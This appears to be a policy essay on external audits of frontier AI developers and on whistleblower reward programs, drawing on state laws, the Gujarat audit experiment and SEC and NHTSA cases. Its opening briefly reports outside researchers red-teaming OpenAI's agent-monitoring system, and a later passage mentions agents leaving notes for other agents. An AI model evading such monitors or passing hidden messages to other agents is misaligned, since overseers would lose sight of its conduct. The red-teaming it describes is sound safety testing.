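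OpenAI has also let outsiders attack one of its safeguards. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents for misbehavior, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March. An outsider learns far more about how a company monitors its agents by trying to get past the monitor than by reading the monitoring policy.

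The companies agreed to all of these reviews voluntarily, and another developer could decline. METR does not accept payment for them, though it receives access and computing credits from the companies. An auditor whose income depends on the company it examines has a stronger reason to be lenient.

### What the law will require

Illinois will be the first of the three states with frontier AI laws to require outside audits. Under SB 315, large frontier developers must have one every year from January 2028. The law sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest. The auditor decides whether the developer is in "substantial compliance", and the public gets a redacted report. The law's ordinary penalties apply.

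"Substantial" gives the auditor a lot of discretion. Suppose a developer promised 50 tests and ran 49. If the missing test was for spelling mistakes in safety warnings, it should not matter much, but if it was for help with biological weapons, it might matter more than the other 49 combined. Readers could not tell from a bare finding of substantial compliance which kind of test was missed. The public report will be much more useful if it lists the failures without redacting them.

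An annual audit also suits some subjects better than others. Brundage and colleagues recommend yearly or twice-yearly reviews for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions and responds to incidents. They would review new models and serious accidents as they arise, and monitor the fastest-changing systems continuously. The trouble at OpenAI developed over about two months, so a yearly audit report would most likely have come out before it started or after it ended.

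Two California laws signed on September 9, 2026 provide for verification bodies (SB 813) and a registry of AI auditors (AB 1405), but neither requires frontier developers to hire a verifier or auditor. The Illinois audit requirement should still cover most of these companies, because the two states define a large frontier developer in much the same way.

Congress could change all this, but it has not passed a frontier AI law. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill by Anthropic as a variation on that act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz also criticizes how much state law the draft would override. The Next Web reported in October that evaluators would need no license under Anthropic's draft, and that the company planned to rewrite the part on state laws because it was "not precise enough". A federal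 law that overrides state laws in broad terms could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They may skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search finds no suitable evaluator. The commitment mainly concerns tests of models, so a company can meet it without letting outsiders check how its managers handle alerts. The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

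### Can anyone audit without agreed standards?

BSA, a trade group for software companies, and other critics object that lawmakers are requiring audits before there are standards to audit against. Accountants have detailed rules, but no rule sets how many hours of attempted misuse a filter must withstand, or how quickly staff must investigate an agent that leaves notes for other agents. Two competent auditors could disagree about the same evidence, and a developer could then hire the more lenient one. A certificate from that auditor might do harm by reassuring customers and regulators who would otherwise ask their own questions.

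Supporters of auditing accept part of this. Brundage and colleagues write that audits need meaningful standards and that companies need strong reasons to comply. They propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, modeled on the one that inspects the auditors of US listed companies.

Much of an auditor's work does not depend on an industry standard. An auditor can check whether a company ran the test it had promised on the model it released. METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report without any agreed rule on how fast AI research should go. Early audits can also help standards develop, because auditors who have worked inside several companies learn which safeguards fail and which tests find nothing. If lawmakers wait for complete standards, the companies will remain almost the only ones with the experience needed to write them.

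The objection is stronger when an auditor has to decide whether a safeguard is good enough. METR's criticism of the February staff survey was such a judgment, and another reviewer might have been more forgiving, but METR published its reasons, so readers could weigh them against the company's. Readers can't do that when an auditor certifies a company as "safe" without giving reasons. Until there are better standards, the first Illinois audits will be more reliable on questions of fact, such as whether a test took place, than in their overall verdicts.

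### When the company wrote the rules

Without outside standards, auditors will rely heavily on each developer's safety framework. The state laws make these frameworks binding, but the developers write most of the promises in them. An auditor who only compares a developer's conduct with those promises will miss any danger the developer left out.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic created a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could break an important promise in its main policy and still pass an audit that checks only the compliance framework.

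Companies can also change their promises. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the third version of Anthropic's main policy is a plan the company can revise at any time, and that readers should not treat it as a set of commitments. California's SB 53 requires a developer to disclose and explain a material change to its published framework within 30 days. An auditor can therefore report that a company dropped a test in March, but the company will still be in compliance in April if it follows the new version.

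Audit results also depend on how a developer words its promises. A pledge to apply "appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break, but a developer that pledges to run 20 named tests before every release breaks its promise if it skips even one. If it runs 18, its audit report will show failures, while a competitor that promised five tests and ran all five will have none. Yet the first developer did more than three times as much testing. Compulsory audits could therefore encourage developers to promise less, unless regulators or customers also compare the frameworks themselves.

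Brundage and colleagues try to avoid this by having auditors also apply the law and the industry's best practices, and choose some of their own tests. At AAL-3, auditors could investigate anything that worried them. That freedom matters most for dangers that nobody thought to write down. Before May 2026, few people would have put a promise about a software package service in a safety framework, so an auditor checking only for substantial compliance would have had little reason to examine such a service.

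## When do auditors paid by the company tell the truth?

In most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Even an auditor who is free to investigate anything may hold back for fear of losing next year's contract.

### The auditor's calculation

Suppose an auditor finds something bad. Write L for the profit it expects to lose by reporting the problem, q for the chance that someone later shows a clean report to be false, and C for what that exposure would cost the auditor. Hiding the problem pays when

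L > q × C.

Say the auditor makes a profit of $300,000 a year from this client and expects to keep it for five more years. If reporting a safety problem makes the client 50% likely to leave, the expected loss, L, is 0.5 × 5 × $300,000, or $750,000. If the auditor hides the problem, it has a 5% chance of being exposed and losing $5 million in business, an expected loss of $250,000. The auditor is therefore $500,000 better off, on average, hiding the problem.

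Regular checks on the auditor's work could raise the chance of exposure to 20%. The expected cost of lying would then be $1 million, and the auditor would do better to tell the truth. If someone other than the client chose and paid the auditor, L would fall close to zero, and even a 5% chance of exposure would be enough to deter lying. Heavier penalties could also work, but with q at 5%, C would have to exceed $15 million, and a small audit firm may not have that much to lose.

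Many auditors would report the problem whatever the consequences for themselves. Others may be biased without knowing it. Some psychologists have argued that people cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, changing the fees might achieve little.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor and negotiated the fee.

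The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for filing false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for two years, while the other 240 stayed with the old one.

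Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

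Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the repeat readings showed that 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

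The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some remained, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so better auditors joining the program can't explain the improvement. This is also evidence that incentives can reduce auditors' bias.

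The plants then became cleaner too. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group. Duflo and colleagues put the reduction at 28% in a later summary. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the gap shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

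Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain why. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases where the plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where it exceeded a limit more than tenfold. Accurate audits changed behavior where plants had reason to fear the regulator's response. An honest audit of an AI company may likewise change little if the only consequence is a $1 million fine.

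### Which part of the reform worked?

We cannot tell from the experiment what random assignment or a central fund would have achieved alone, because every plant in the new system got all the changes. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each part separately.

Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonuses began, while reports under the old system did not change. This suggests that the bonuses helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms reported more accurately at plants in the old system after a recent repeat visit to one of their clients there.

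Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay, checks and outside assignment depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher pay and keep inventing readings. Even with checks, auditors would have a reason to be known as lenient if companies chose them. And an auditor assigned at random still needs a fee that covers the work. These arguments are convincing, but they are economic reasoning rather than results of the experiment.

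The researchers tentatively estimated that the reforms' benefits were $7,300 per plant and their costs were $1,300. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015. But the study covers only two years, and the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

### More competition can mean more lenient inspections

Competition between inspectors can make them more lenient, because a company that hires an inspector may mainly want to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied car emissions tests at private garages in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. Most of them also sell repairs, which bring in far more than the test. Owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next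 year.

The researchers analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other test stations between 2007 and 2010. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, so roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times that effect.

The effect was small, but other comparisons suggest that competition caused it. Nearby rivals had no such effect on stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, which had no customers to lose. The effect was also concentrated among older cars, whose results were easier to manipulate. Stations in their first year responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones, probably because they had to win customers. This happened even though the state checked every station at least once in 2010 and revoked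 66 licenses.

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings. For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this difference to compare those industries.

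The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch gained more business, and their ratings became a poorer guide to a bond's risk. In one of the researchers' estimates, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. Companies' accounts predicted defaults as well as before, so defaults in those industries had not simply become harder to predict.

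However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in the later paper *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, adjusted further for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The evidence from governments' credit ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that the two older agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch expanded but lower after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. Regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. The emissions tests therefore provide better evidence that competition makes inspectors lenient than the credit ratings do.

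Who pays also seems to matter in factory inspections. Many Western brands require their suppliers to pass audits of working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier rather than the buyer paid, when the team had visited that supplier before, and when the team had less training. The researchers did not assign auditors at random, so suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways. But the payment result agrees with the one from Gujarat.

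### Inspecting the auditors after Enron

After Enron collapsed, Congress let companies keep choosing and paying their own auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States and can fine or bar them. Three former chairmen of the federal securities regulator testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed.

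In about 46% of the audits that PCAOB staff reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately selects many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, poor auditing was still not rare after two decades of inspections.

The inspections do seem to have improved audits. Some foreign governments, including China's, kept the board from inspecting auditors in their countries, even those with clients listed in New York. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with foreign auditors the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The companies still paid the auditors, so a higher chance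 of exposure can improve audits even when L stays the same.

### The certified dam at Brumadinho

On January 25, 2019, a mining waste dam owned by Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in southeastern Brazil and killed 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had certified the dam as stable about four months earlier.

Vale had hired TÜV SÜD to certify the dam and also paid it for other consulting work. Brazilian prosecutors allege that Vale had dropped another engineering firm, Tractebel, after it declined to certify the dam. TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09. A factor of 1 means a dam is on the point of failing, and experts advising Vale had recommended a minimum of 1.3. In an email that investigators later obtained, one of the engineers doubted the dam would pass and expected Vale to press the firm to sign anyway. TÜV SÜD has denied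 responsibility for the collapse.

The inspectors risked severe punishment. In 2020 prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, including five from TÜV SÜD. But a certifier who expects the dam to stand for another year may see little chance of ever being punished, while the loss of a contract is immediate. An auditor in Gujarat might learn within two weeks that someone had repeated a measurement, whereas no independent team repeated the assessment at Brumadinho before the dam failed.

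An auditor of an AI company could be in the same position. If it overlooks a weak safeguard against biological weapons, nothing may happen for years, and the mistake could contribute to many deaths before anyone discovers it.

### How AI auditors depend on developers

When the yearly Illinois audits begin in 2028, each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. Morrison Foerster notes that the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other and that payment cannot depend on the results. These rules prevent an explicit deal to pay for a clean report, but an auditor can still hope that a favorable report will get it hired again.

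The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the ban covers consulting work like TÜV SÜD's for Vale. The lead auditor must sign the audit report, and the report must disclose conflicts of interest. But the audit provisions don't limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor, or provide for repeat audits or for an outside party to assign the auditor. They guarantee state officials only a redacted copy of the report, which will make a lenient audit harder to spot. The penalties that Levi and colleagues describe apply to the developer, so an auditor that does poor work faces little risk under this law.

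Few people can audit frontier AI. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized organizations had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating it. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. There are also few clients, so an auditor working for three large developers would lose a third of its audit income if one of them left.

One advantage of a small market is that a developer that dislikes its auditor has few others to try. This may change as the Illinois law creates demand for audits and new firms enter the market needing their first clients. New York's newest test stations were the most responsive to competition, so regulators should look especially closely at the first audits by new AI auditors. They should also be suspicious of low prices, because in Gujarat a price well below the cost of the work was a sign that auditors weren't doing it.

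The field is also small enough that people move between auditors and developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Miles Brundage, who now leads an institute that promotes AI auditing, both used to work at OpenAI. Having worked at a developer helps an auditor know where to look, but an auditor may also go easy on former colleagues or on a company they hope to join. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction.

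Reviewers who take no fee can still depend on the company. METR, for example, needs developers to give it access. Brundage and colleagues warn that such reviewers may avoid findings that could cause them to lose future access. For a voluntary reviewer, L therefore includes the value of future access, and paying the reviewer from a different source would not change that. A legal right of access would help more. Illinois gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but only after the developer has chosen that auditor.

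### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it changes the auditor's incentives | Evidence | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A lenient auditor cannot count on being hired again | Part of the Gujarat reform | Auditors are few and have different specialties |
| Pooled fee | The client no longer controls the auditor's income | Part of the Gujarat reform; factory auditors found more when the buyer paid | Someone has to set the fee and collect it |
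| Re-audits | A false report is more likely to come to light | Part of the Gujarat reform; PCAOB inspections | They need a second expert team and preserved evidence |
| Rotation | Keeping a client happy is worth less | Weak; Gujarat's old system already had a three-year limit | Each new auditor must learn a complicated company from scratch |
| Liability for auditors | Exposure costs more | The threat did not prevent the Brumadinho certification | A small auditor cannot pay for a large disaster |

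Re-audits look like the most useful first step. Evidence from both Gujarat and the PCAOB supports them, and they can work even while developers choose their own auditors. A second team could rerun one in five of the first auditor's tests and check a sample of its documents, choosing both only after the first audit was finished. The developer would have to keep the relevant logs and a copy of the model as it was during the audit, because otherwise a different result might only mean that the model had changed.

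Accuracy bonuses are harder to apply to AI audits. Two teams measuring smoke from the same chimney should get similar numbers, but much of an AI audit is a matter of judgment. If auditors' pay depended on matching a second team's findings, they might report whatever they expected that team to say. Bonuses would be safer for questions of fact.

Developers should be able to afford a pooled fee. If five developers each paid $2 million a year, the fund would have $10 million, less than an hour and a half of Anthropic's recent revenue. According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois can already charge large frontier developers a proportional share of the cost of administering the law. Lawmakers could extend that fee to cover audits and re-audits.

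Brundage and colleagues also discuss having insurers pay for audits, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. They do not recommend a particular payment model, since there is so little evidence. Insurers would have good reason to care about ordinary losses such as data theft, but less reason to care about a catastrophe far larger than the policy limit, because they would not have to cover most of it.

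Rotating auditors seems the least promising remedy on its own. Factory auditors found fewer violations on repeat visits, which suggests familiarity can be a problem. But Gujarat's auditors had to leave a plant after three years and still falsified their readings, perhaps because a lenient auditor could easily find other clients. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it would at an AI company.

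Liability would have the most effect if it did not depend on a disaster. For example, a regulator could suspend an auditor for certifying a test that never took place, whether or not anyone was hurt. Making auditors pay for all the harm a model causes would probably drive the small ones out of the market. It would do little to deter the rest, since an auditor with $5 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether the damage is $10 million or $10 billion.

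### The case for letting companies choose

Developers have reasonable objections to random assignment. Apollo Research mainly studies deception by AI models, while another evaluator, SecureBio, specializes in biological risks, so a random draw could assign an evaluator with the wrong expertise. It could also cause delays, because a new team might spend weeks learning a developer's systems, while a team that already knows them can start work at once.

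Confidentiality is probably the most serious concern. An auditor may see model weights, unreleased research and security flaws, and some auditors also work for competitors. The Daily Herald reported that after Anthropic and others raised concerns, Illinois lawmakers amended their bill to clarify auditors' qualifications and how to protect proprietary information. Under the act, a developer can require auditors to work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. The developer may still answer auditors more candidly if it has chosen and trusts them.

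A careful developer might also choose a strict auditor to show customers that it has nothing to hide. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Choosing a strict auditor only reassures customers if they can tell strict auditors from lenient ones, which is difficult when they see only redacted reports.

These are better arguments against a random draw than against outside selection. A regulator could keep a list of auditors who meet security requirements and pick one with the right expertise for each developer, for perhaps three years at a time. The developer could object to an auditor for a specific reason, such as work for a competitor, but could not choose the replacement. For urgent tests before a launch, the developer could still hire anyone it liked, as long as those tests did not replace the yearly audit.

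## Do whistleblower rewards bring out more true reports?

An engineer who skipped a test on a manager's orders already knows what an auditor might need months to find out. But Dyck and colleagues found that employees who speak up often suffer in their careers. The United States has tried to encourage reports despite this risk by paying people for information.

### How the American programs pay

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower program in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. Anyone can report a breach of securities law to the agency, and they can stay anonymous if they use a lawyer. The information must come from their own knowledge or analysis, and they must send it before the authorities ask them about the subject. If it leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC must pay them 10 to 30% of the money it collects.

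According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency normally pays the full 30% if that comes to no more than $5 million and the whistleblower has done nothing that counts against them. When setting the percentage for larger awards, it considers how important the information was and how much the person helped investigators. Reporting to the employer first can raise the percentage, while waiting too long or taking part in the misconduct can lower it.

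Suppose the SEC fines a company $10 million but collects only $6 million before the company goes bankrupt. The whistleblower could receive between $600,000 and $1.8 million, and would normally get the higher figure. In one 2025 case the SEC granted an award but paid nothing, because it had not yet collected any money.

Congress passed the False Claims Act, the law behind qui tam suits, in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union Army, and greatly strengthened it in 1986. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) describes how a suit proceeds. The whistleblower files it in secret, and the Justice Department investigates without telling the company. The department has 60 days at first, but extensions usually stretch this to about two years. It then joins the case about a quarter of the time.

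A successful whistleblower keeps 15 to 25% of the recovery if the department joins the suit, or 25 to 30% if it declines and the whistleblower carries on alone. The sums can be large because a company may owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Only the first person to file can collect, and a suit cannot simply repeat allegations that are already public.

The closest precedent for a safety reward is the program at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Congress authorized it in 2015 for employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers. They can report a dangerous defect, or a company's failure to tell the agency about one, even if nobody has been hurt. The reward is again 10 to 30% of the money collected when sanctions exceed $1 million. If the company has an internal reporting system that protects against retaliation,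 employees normally have to use it first, unless they reasonably expect retaliation anyway or believe the company already knows.

NHTSA can reward a whistleblower only after it collects a penalty, so a defect alone doesn't lead to a reward. Carmakers must tell the agency promptly once they find a safety defect, and much of the agency's power to impose penalties comes from that duty. The program works for car safety partly because the law already specifies what a company must do when it learns of a danger.

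### The Hyundai and Kia engines

Kim Gwang-ho was a veteran engineer at Hyundai in South Korea. In 2015 he saw an internal report indicating that the company had not done enough about a fault in its Theta II engines, which could make a car stall at speed or catch fire. He took documents to NHTSA in August 2016. Hyundai fired him that November and accused him of leaking trade secrets.

Four years later, NHTSA concluded that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had been too slow to recall 1.6 million vehicles and had given the agency inaccurate information about the recalls. It announced penalties of $210 million, but the companies had to pay only $81 million up front. They agreed to spend another $56 million on safety improvements and would owe the remaining $73 million only if they broke the agreement.

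In November 2021 NHTSA made the program's first award, paying Kim more than $24 million, the full 30% of the $81 million. The agency did not finish the detailed rules for its rewards until December 2024, so when Kim came forward he had little idea what he might receive or when.

The case shows that one engineer with the right documents can help a regulator punish two very large companies, but it isn't evidence that the reward made him report. The penalty took more than four years, and he lost his job within three months.

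### Do larger rewards attract better cases?

To measure how rewards affect reporting, researchers need to compare people who face different rewards for the same kind of report. Dey and colleagues did this using the False Claims Act, a national law that each federal appeals court interprets for its own region. Three appeals court decisions made suits under the act more lucrative. In 2002, for example, one court ruled that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint. Using 5,138 suits filed between 1994 and 2012, the researchers compared lower courts in those regions, before and after the decisions, with courts elsewhere.

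After a decision that raised rewards, the affected courts received 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department's investigations became 36.5% longer, which Dey and colleagues take as a sign that more of the claims deserved attention. The share of suits the department joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%. If the larger rewards had mainly attracted weak claims, both shares should have fallen.

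The number of suits in other courts did not drop, which suggests that whistleblowers were not simply moving their suits to the more generous courts. The government's own fraud cases, which involve no whistleblower, did not change as much. But the improvement in quality was small, and a settlement is an imperfect sign that a claim is true. Stronger incentives in states' own versions of the act also do not seem to have brought more or better suits. Overall, larger rewards seem to bring out somewhat more reports without making them worse.

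The typical whistleblower still takes a considerable gamble. On average, 18.5% of suits settled, the average settlement was $3.8 million, and whistleblowers kept about a fifth. The expected reward is therefore

0.185 × $3.8 million × 0.2 = about $140,000.

Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 lower than that of similar colleagues for up to ten years after they filed. The expected reward more than covers that loss, but the income figures come from the neighborhoods where people lived rather than from their pay slips. At those odds, more than four in five whistleblowers would also receive nothing, and those who get paid wait four years on average. Someone with a mortgage may reasonably care more about the likely outcome, which is no reward, than about the average reward.

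### What whistleblowers add to enforcement

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, by Call, Martin and colleagues, examines federal cases against companies that had misstated their finances. Of the 1,133 companies that faced such cases between 1978 and 2012, 145 had at least one whistleblower, according to a summary by the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. Cases with a whistleblower had higher penalties for companies and employees and longer prison sentences for guilty executives, and regulators started proceedings sooner.

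The study controlled for many other differences between cases, but whistleblowers may still have been drawn to the worst frauds, where penalties would have been high anyway. Nearly all of the period it covers also came before the SEC's reward program. The study is good evidence that inside information helps investigators, but it provides little evidence about whether payment brings in more of it.

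Deterrence may matter more than the cases themselves. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) measured how spending by Medicare, the government health insurance program for older and disabled Americans, changed after successful whistleblower suits. The study covered dozens of suits against hundreds of defendants over four kinds of alleged fraud, including inflated claims for unusually expensive patients and unnecessary hospital stays after a spinal operation called kyphoplasty.

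For each one, he built a comparison group from similar kinds of care that the suits had not touched, and used it to estimate what Medicare would have spent without the suit. In the five years after the suits, Medicare spent $18.9 billion less than estimated on the types of care they targeted, even after he subtracted increases in spending on substitutes. These savings were about ten times the $1.9 billion in settlements. Running the whistleblower system cost federal agencies less than $108.5 million in 2018. A separate analysis of kyphoplasty found no sign that patients had suffered.

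These were some of the largest successful cases, so the average suit probably saves much less. Leder-Luis also does not estimate how much fraud there would be without the existing law. But the savings would exceed the system's costs even if he had overstated them several times over.

When false billing to Medicare stops, the change shows up in Medicare's records. Accounting fraud is harder to count because most of it stays hidden. The accounting researchers Philip Berger and Heemin Lee therefore used the F-score, which rates how closely a company's accounts resemble those of companies known to have committed fraud. They compared companies that faced whistleblower rewards for the first time under the SEC's Dodd-Frank program with companies that already faced them under state laws, often because a state pension fund owned their shares. The program changed less for the second group. After Dodd-Frank,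 fraud scores fell by up to 22% more at the newly exposed companies, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*

An earlier estimate by Lee was smaller, with the SEC program and the state laws each reducing the probability of accounting fraud by about 7%, according to Chicago Booth Review. Both figures rely on a statistical warning sign rather than proven frauds, and a company could improve its score by hiding its fraud better. Dodd-Frank also strengthened protection against retaliation, so the rewards may not have caused all of the reduction.

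### Will people lie for the money?

When Dey and colleagues compared courts, they found that larger rewards did not lower the share of suits that succeeded. This eased a worry from the 2019 draft of their study, in which they noted that only about 30% of suits settled and feared that rewards were producing many claims without merit. A large reward might tempt people to invent misconduct or to report every suspicion in the hope that one pays off. Even if larger rewards don't raise the share of bad claims, a program can still attract many of them.

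The SEC's experience suggests that the main burden is sorting through tips. The agency received about 27,000 in fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. It barred five people that year for repeatedly claiming awards that had no plausible connection to their tips. A false tip earns nothing unless it survives an investigation and produces a penalty, and anyone who wants an SEC award must sign their submission under penalty of perjury. False tips can still hurt innocent companies, because even an investigation that finds nothing takes up their time and leaves them with legal fees.

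### Will they wait for the penalty to grow?

A whistleblower who collects a share of the penalty may earn more if the misconduct continues. If a contractor overcharges the government by $1 million a year and will have to pay back three times the loss, an employee due a 20% share gains $600,000 in reward for every year they keep quiet.

Waiting to report is risky because a colleague might file first or the government might find the fraud itself. After one year, waiting another year would double the reward from $600,000 to $1.2 million, so waiting raises the expected reward if the chance of losing it is below 50%. After five years, another year would raise the reward only from $3 million to $3.6 million, so that chance would have to be below about 17%. The temptation to wait is therefore strongest early on, when few other people know about the fraud.

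Some whistleblowers do delay reporting, and the SEC can discourage this by reducing their awards, as it did for unreasonable delay in eight cases in fiscal 2025. Most whistleblowers do not seem to wait long. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that at least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, though few of them had a reward to wait for. A safety program should probably penalize delay more heavily than the SEC does, because a year of silence about a dangerous engine could lead to deaths as well as financial losses.

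### Will they go around their own company?

Companies often complain that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government when a manager could have fixed the problem quickly. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, makes this argument about a Justice Department program that began in 2024. The program pays only for misconduct the department does not already know about, so an employee who tells the company first may lose the reward if the company then reports itself. The company has a reason to report quickly, since doing so within 120 days of an internal complaint can help it avoid prosecution.

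This is a sensible worry about that program's design, but Dey and colleagues found no sign of the problem under the False Claims Act. A little over half of whistleblowing employees went to their employer first, and that percentage did not change noticeably when rewards rose. According to their lawsuits, most of the companies ignored the complaint and only 6% opened an internal investigation. The typical company is probably more responsive than that, because these are the whistleblowers' own accounts and complaints that a company resolved would rarely end in a lawsuit.

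NHTSA normally requires employees to report internally before going to the agency. This directly addresses the companies' complaint, but it also means dishonest managers are warned that evidence is about to go to the regulator. The SEC pays more to people who try reporting internally first but doesn't require it, which seems better suited to serious misconduct.

### Does payment displace conscience?

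Rewards might make some people hesitate to report a danger they would otherwise report because they think it is right, since they don't want to look like bounty hunters. Among the 30 well-known whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied, at least 87% appeared to have moral motives and 27% had financial ones, and several had both. Beri and Baker also cite research in which people who had filed qui tam suits against drug companies gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they could expect large rewards.

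Whistleblowers have an incentive to describe themselves this way, and interviews with people who reported miss anyone deterred by the offer of money. In a 2010 survey experiment, the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found that a reward could reduce people's willingness to report, particularly if it was small and they already found the misconduct outrageous. A program that promises a large reward and then pays a small one could therefore do more harm than one that appeals only to duty. But in the court comparisons, which involve real suits and money, reporting increased when rewards rose.

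### Britain's case against rewards

British regulators made most of these objections in 2014, when the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority looked at the American programs and advised Parliament not to copy them. They argued there was no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. Rewards, they said, would help only the few people whose information led to a fine and would not protect the rest. They thought a program would need a costly bureaucracy and could undermine companies' internal channels. They also feared that opportunists would spread rumors or entrap colleagues, and that courts would distrust paid witnesses.

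The economists Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo argued in *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* that several common objections to rewards had no supporting evidence or conflicted with the existing evidence. In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, they reviewed research on how much new information rewards produce, whether they deter wrongdoing and what they cost to run, and found it "rather encouraging".

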